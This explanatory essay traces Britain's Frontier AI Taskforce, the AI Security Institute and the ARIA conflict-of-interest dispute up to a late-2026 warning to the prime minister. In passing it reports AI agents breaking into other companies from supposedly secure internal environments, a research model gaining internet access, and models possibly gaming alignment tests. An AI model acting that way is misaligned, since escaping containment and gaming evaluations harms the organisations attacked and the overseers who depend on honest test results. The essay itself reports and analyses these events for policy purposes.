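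The public learned of the job on 2 September. Clifford was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Stan noted that the Guardian had said senior MPs forced him out.

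The resignation did not satisfy Onwurah, who said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald allowed Clifford to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Until then, he ruled out new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. He gave no example of a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

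Hogarth could sell his shares, but Clifford had a duty to advance Anthropic's interests for as long as he held his job there. Much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI, so proper recusal would have kept him out of a good part of the agency's business. On this comparison, Hogarth's continuing work at Plural deserved more attention than the shares that dominated his evidence to the Lords. That work was probably a milder conflict than Clifford's if Plural owned few companies within the Taskforce's scope, but the register doesn't give the number.

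Clifford's case also shows that a private assurance from officials settles little, since they had approved his arrangement before Parliament heard of it. Like Clifford, Sunak was a former colleague of Hogarth's who joined Anthropic. Kornaraki pointed out that he became an adviser to the company after leaving office. Selling shares when taking up a public role does not address the jobs a person takes after leaving it. In Hogarth's case, Munby left those to the government's standard rules on later appointments.

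### The first eleven weeks

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth publicly called for specialists to volunteer through an online form. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published his first progress report on 7 September, eleven weeks into the job. By then he had recruited Yarin Gal of Oxford as research director and Ollie Ilott from Downing Street to run the organisation. His researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them, compared with Rajkumar's three when he started. This is a crude measure of progress because it counts the experience the Taskforce had hired and leaves out anything it had learned. Hogarth told the Lords that he had ten people, and that companies were offering such people ten times the pay to stay in the private sector.

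Some existing government advisers disliked the suggestion that the department knew nothing. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear of a lack of expertise after seven years of working with government. He was also nervous about the attention going to £100 million when the national research funder had about £7 billion a year.

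The progress report renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the change acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. Hogarth argued that government should do this work because companies should not be "marking their own homework", a complaint he had made in his essay. His view of the race had not changed either. He told the Lords that companies and countries were racing, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. But he now proposed building expertise inside the state, which would let officials judge the danger but would not slow anyone down.

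The Taskforce needed access to AI companies' models to test them. According to its progress report, the leading companies had committed to "deep model access". According to TIME's 2025 account of the negotiations, however, the companies had promised "early or priority access" without settling the technical details. The government then asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, since the Taskforce had no legal power to demand anything.

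### The advisers and their critics

The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, provided scientific expertise. Three members were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, represented patients and clinicians. Clifford was vice-chair.

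Baroness Harding told Hogarth she was struck that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She thought he was building a team from a single discipline, when the great innovations of modern science happen where disciplines meet. Hogarth asked for patience and promised more appointments. He called it "a sequencing challenge", because officials were already hearing about serious increases in some national security risks. To show that such threats reach ordinary people, he recalled the WannaCry attack, which had shut down processes at more than 80 National Health Service trusts. This is a fair defence of starting with national security, but it doesn't explain why an ethicist had to wait, since adding one to an advisory board takes little effort. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the Trades Union Congress had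 launched its own AI taskforce, to campaign for workers' rights, in the week that the government announced the board.

Journalists put the complaint more harshly. On 14 September 2023, Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". In December, Spiked declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed billionaires including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

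People worried about extinction, including Hogarth, did have influence. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction in May, became one of the Taskforce's first partners. So did ARC Evals, a group that tests models for catastrophic risks and grew out of a research centre Christiano had co-founded. Several of the new researchers came from similar organisations. But these connections alone don't show that the Taskforce had been captured. Its first subjects were cyberattacks and biological weapons, which security officials would have wanted to study in any case. It also brought in two specialists from the Collective Intelligence Project to develop tests of AI's effects on society, and Downing Street did not adopt the slowdown Hogarth had argued for.

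The concern was also older than the lobbying of 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British worries about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when impressive work at companies such as DeepMind began to raise them, although regulators at the time focused on issues such as bias. This longer history does not show that the worries were justified, but it makes a sudden takeover by American billionaires a less convincing explanation. Harding's narrower criticism is more convincing. Ministers seeking advice on a technology that would affect everyone began by asking a small circle of people, many of whom already agreed with one another.

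### Preparing for the summit

When Hogarth appeared before the Lords, seven weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park, he gave the short time left as a reason for doing a few things well. On 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in capacity, to 150 years of combined experience, and that the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, some working on deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The Taskforce had also helped to establish Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Clifford, meanwhile, led the negotiations between governments as one of Sunak's two representatives.

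According to a later progress report by the AI Safety Institute, the summit opened on 1 November with demonstrations by the Taskforce's researchers, who wanted to give the politicians some evidence to discuss. Sunak had already announced the Taskforce's replacement. On 2 November the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to Stowell about the change. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) described a permanent AI Safety Institute whose mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". Hogarth stayed on as chair.

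## What became of the proposals by 2026

By December 2026, nobody had carried out any of Hogarth's six main proposals in full. Governments and companies had carried out parts of four, mostly parts that did not require any company to give up its lead.

| Proposal | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment research | Partly done | Britain pays for some, but nobody has a method they can rely on for much stronger systems |
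| Cooperation between companies | Partly done | Companies issue joint warnings and admit some outside evaluators, but the leaders have not merged |
| Government oversight | Partly done | British officials test models before release, but cannot demand access or block a launch |
| Sworn testimony | Partly done | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have testified to the US Senate |
| An international laboratory | Not done | The leading companies are still commercial rivals |
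| A slower race | Not done | Companies have paused briefly, while progress has sped up |

### Testing without legal powers

In Britain, oversight is mainly the job of the AI Security Institute, which replaced the Taskforce in November 2023. Its staff test leading models before and after companies release them. They study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it can do AI research or copy itself without human help. In June 2026 the Institute listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Three years earlier the department had employed one researcher with experience of such systems.

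The Institute has no statutory powers, so it can examine a model only if the company agrees. In autumn 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). In a written answer of 31 March 2025, the minister Feryal Clark still spoke of an ambition to legislate. But when an MP asked that July whether the AI Security Institute would receive statutory powers, she offered none and replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament,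 *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords much the same answer in October (Parallel Parliament), and the government repeated it there in January 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

Under this approach, a medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator checks a lending model. That suits most software, but an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. No hospital or bank was using these agents, so medical and financial regulators would have had nothing to inspect. In a September letter about ARIA, which UK Parliament published, Dame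 Chi Onwurah also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

The voluntary system has one advantage. A company that fears a regulator may show it only what the law requires, but may show more to advisers who cannot punish it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the Institute as being in a delicate position, keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers as calls for regulation grow louder. But a company's goodwill is least dependable when it has something to hide, and testers most need to see the strongest model.

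Other governments have had mixed results. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate the largest models and fine their developers. In the United States, the head of the equivalent institute resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent director, according to Stanciuc (2026). The White House then announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. In Britain, MPs have had trouble overseeing the Institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week.

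### The new name and Hogarth's later tenure

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's reason, quoted in SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, was a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". These included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. In the announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, Kyle called the change a "logical next step" that would help the economy grow.

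AI Now criticised the Institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. The group thought the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, although such systems have weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The worry about mixed motives is sensible, because a ministry that wants to use a system has a reason to hope it passes its tests. AI Now did not show that the Institute had weakened any test.

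For people who share Hogarth's fears, the new name changed less than it seemed to. In a letter of 24 February, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The Institute still studies alignment, and it also studies control, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. Critics concerned with present harms had more reason to object, because ministers said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

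Hogarth remained chair through the change of name, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register listed his last term as ending on 9 December 2025, but the department last updated it in February 2025, so it would not show a later extension. He probably stayed on after that term, because the Institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. The website also correctly listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, a post he left that summer, which suggests it was up to date.

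There is less evidence for the months since. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, had replaced Beaumont as director, and that the government had scrapped the department that kept the register. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment but did not name the chair. Leung was also to advise a new AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance. Saran's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026) had reported on that taskforce in July. It is separate from the one Hogarth led in 2023.

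### Alignment, cooperation and testimony

Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on alignment. The British government has added public money through the Institute, which has given more than £15 million in research grants and also has its own staff working on the problem. It is hard to tell whether anyone's spending has made AI safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game the tests, so a high score may not show that a model is safe. A company could therefore double its alignment budget without learning whether the money had helped.

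The companies have cooperated more in public than they did in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has published two essays arguing that "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the second essay sets out what legislation should contain, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies have jointly urged a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. These steps are useful, but none of them requires a company to delay its next model. None of the leading laboratories has taken up Hogarth's suggestion of a merger.

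Legislators quickly took up the idea of sworn testimony. On 16 May 2023, five weeks after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee alongside the AI critic Gary Marcus. Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell appeared before the same subcommittee in July. Hogarth had imagined independent experts cross-examining the heads of laboratories, but at these hearings the senators asked the questions and the experts gave their own evidence. How much testimony reveals also depends on the witness. Mowshowitz relays reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, mostly told Congress in late 2026 that he did not know or could not recall.

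The companies have moved further from Hogarth's CERN model. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, governments that wanted to turn it into a public laboratory would have to buy out or overrule its new shareholders. In 2023 the obstacle was mainly political, but now the price alone would deter most finance ministers.

### Did the race slow?

The available measurements suggest that progress has sped up. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment commissioned by Anthropic. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic's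 progress without this help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio also notes METR's close ties to the industry. Still, the estimate fits Hogarth's prediction that developers would gradually remove people from the work of improving AI. The end point is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human control. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, observed in October that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were working to achieve it while warning of its dangers.

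Hogarth wanted a slower race to gain time for safety research, and faster progress reduces that time whatever its cause. If progress doubles in speed, researchers who thought they had ten years have five. Better tools would speed up even a careful company, so faster progress does not by itself prove that anyone is racing harder.

AI companies have sometimes paused or slowed training despite competition. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The AI Security Institute found that leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities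 of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company with a lead of that size would keep nearly all of it after an eleven-day pause like OpenAI's, but the six-month halt that the pause letter requested could have used up most or all of it.

According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited this decision in November when they declared it "not a safe AI company". The campaigners at the Future of Life Institute used the headline *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

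The game of two laboratories helps explain Anthropic's decision but does not excuse it. In the game, even a laboratory that fears disaster does slightly better by hurrying if its rival hurries. The decision is what one would expect from a company that fears disaster and distrusts its rivals, but also from one that simply wants to win, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is at work. A promise to pause if rivals also paused would be better evidence of fear, provided someone could check whether the rivals had paused.

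### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026 the Institute's directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked them to publish it the next day. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter's central judgement that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The directors wrote that they believed this, "though remain highly uncertain".

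They gave several reasons. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. Recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Existing safety techniques had significant limitations, and no reliable evidence showed that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute had also found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises the yearly increase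 in task length from nearly threefold to more than fivefold.

De Zoete and Burnikell added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once the acceleration was under way. This is a good reason to prepare early, because a government that waits for certainty may be too late to act. The claim is also hard to test, since a lack of clear evidence cannot count against it. Ministers who accept it need to decide in advance which results would make them intervene, or they could use the warning to justify any response, including none.

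Burnham read the uncertain judgement aloud to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November, and said the outlook was not "all doom". In his own words he was less guarded, telling the MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles on which he wants international agreement:

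- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered other countries the Institute's expertise. The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His government had also put another £500 million into cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to the Institute.

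The third principle is close to Hogarth's complaint that companies were marking their own homework. But Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to help evaluate their models, without announcing any law that would compel them. The cyber security bill he promoted in the same statement covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and would not regulate the training of frontier models. He also did not propose a limit on the speed of AI development. In September several heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) replied in *We must pressure AI companies* that governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it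 will be about five times what it is now by then.

Hogarth had predicted that it would probably take "a major misuse event" to rouse governments. Burnham spoke a week after a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although better detection may account for some of the increase. The attack made the warning more urgent but does not fully explain it, since the Institute had been gathering its evidence for months.

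### Knowledge and restraint

On a favourable reading, Hogarth and his successors gave the state knowledge it badly needed. In 2023 ministers had to rely on the companies' accounts of what their models could do. By 2026 Burnham, as prime minister, could receive a warning from his own specialists, backed by measurements, and publish it the next day. Without their work, he would have had to choose between the companies' accounts and those of their critics.

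The less favourable reading is that the testing did not change the race. No regulator ordered OpenAI's pause in September, Anthropic gave up its commitments while the Institute was fully staffed, and progress sped up throughout. This reading has more support on the question of speed, though nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the Institute. Its testers may also have made particular models safer without delaying them, which would be valuable even if the race did not slow.

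Both readings can be true, because the Institute mostly measures what models can do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns how close its rivals are may drop precautions to stay ahead, so measuring capabilities can make a race slightly worse. The effect is probably small here, since companies already study each other's public models closely. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that prompt, credible news that a rival has slowed down would help more than capability measurements. An inspector with a right of entry could supply that news by checking how much computing power each company was using for training.

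Cotra considers such checks valuable, but she worries that discussion of verification has run ahead of the science. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an inspector could check. It would be easier to verify that a company had stopped a training run than that a model was safe, so governments could start with checks on training runs while researchers work out how to verify safety.
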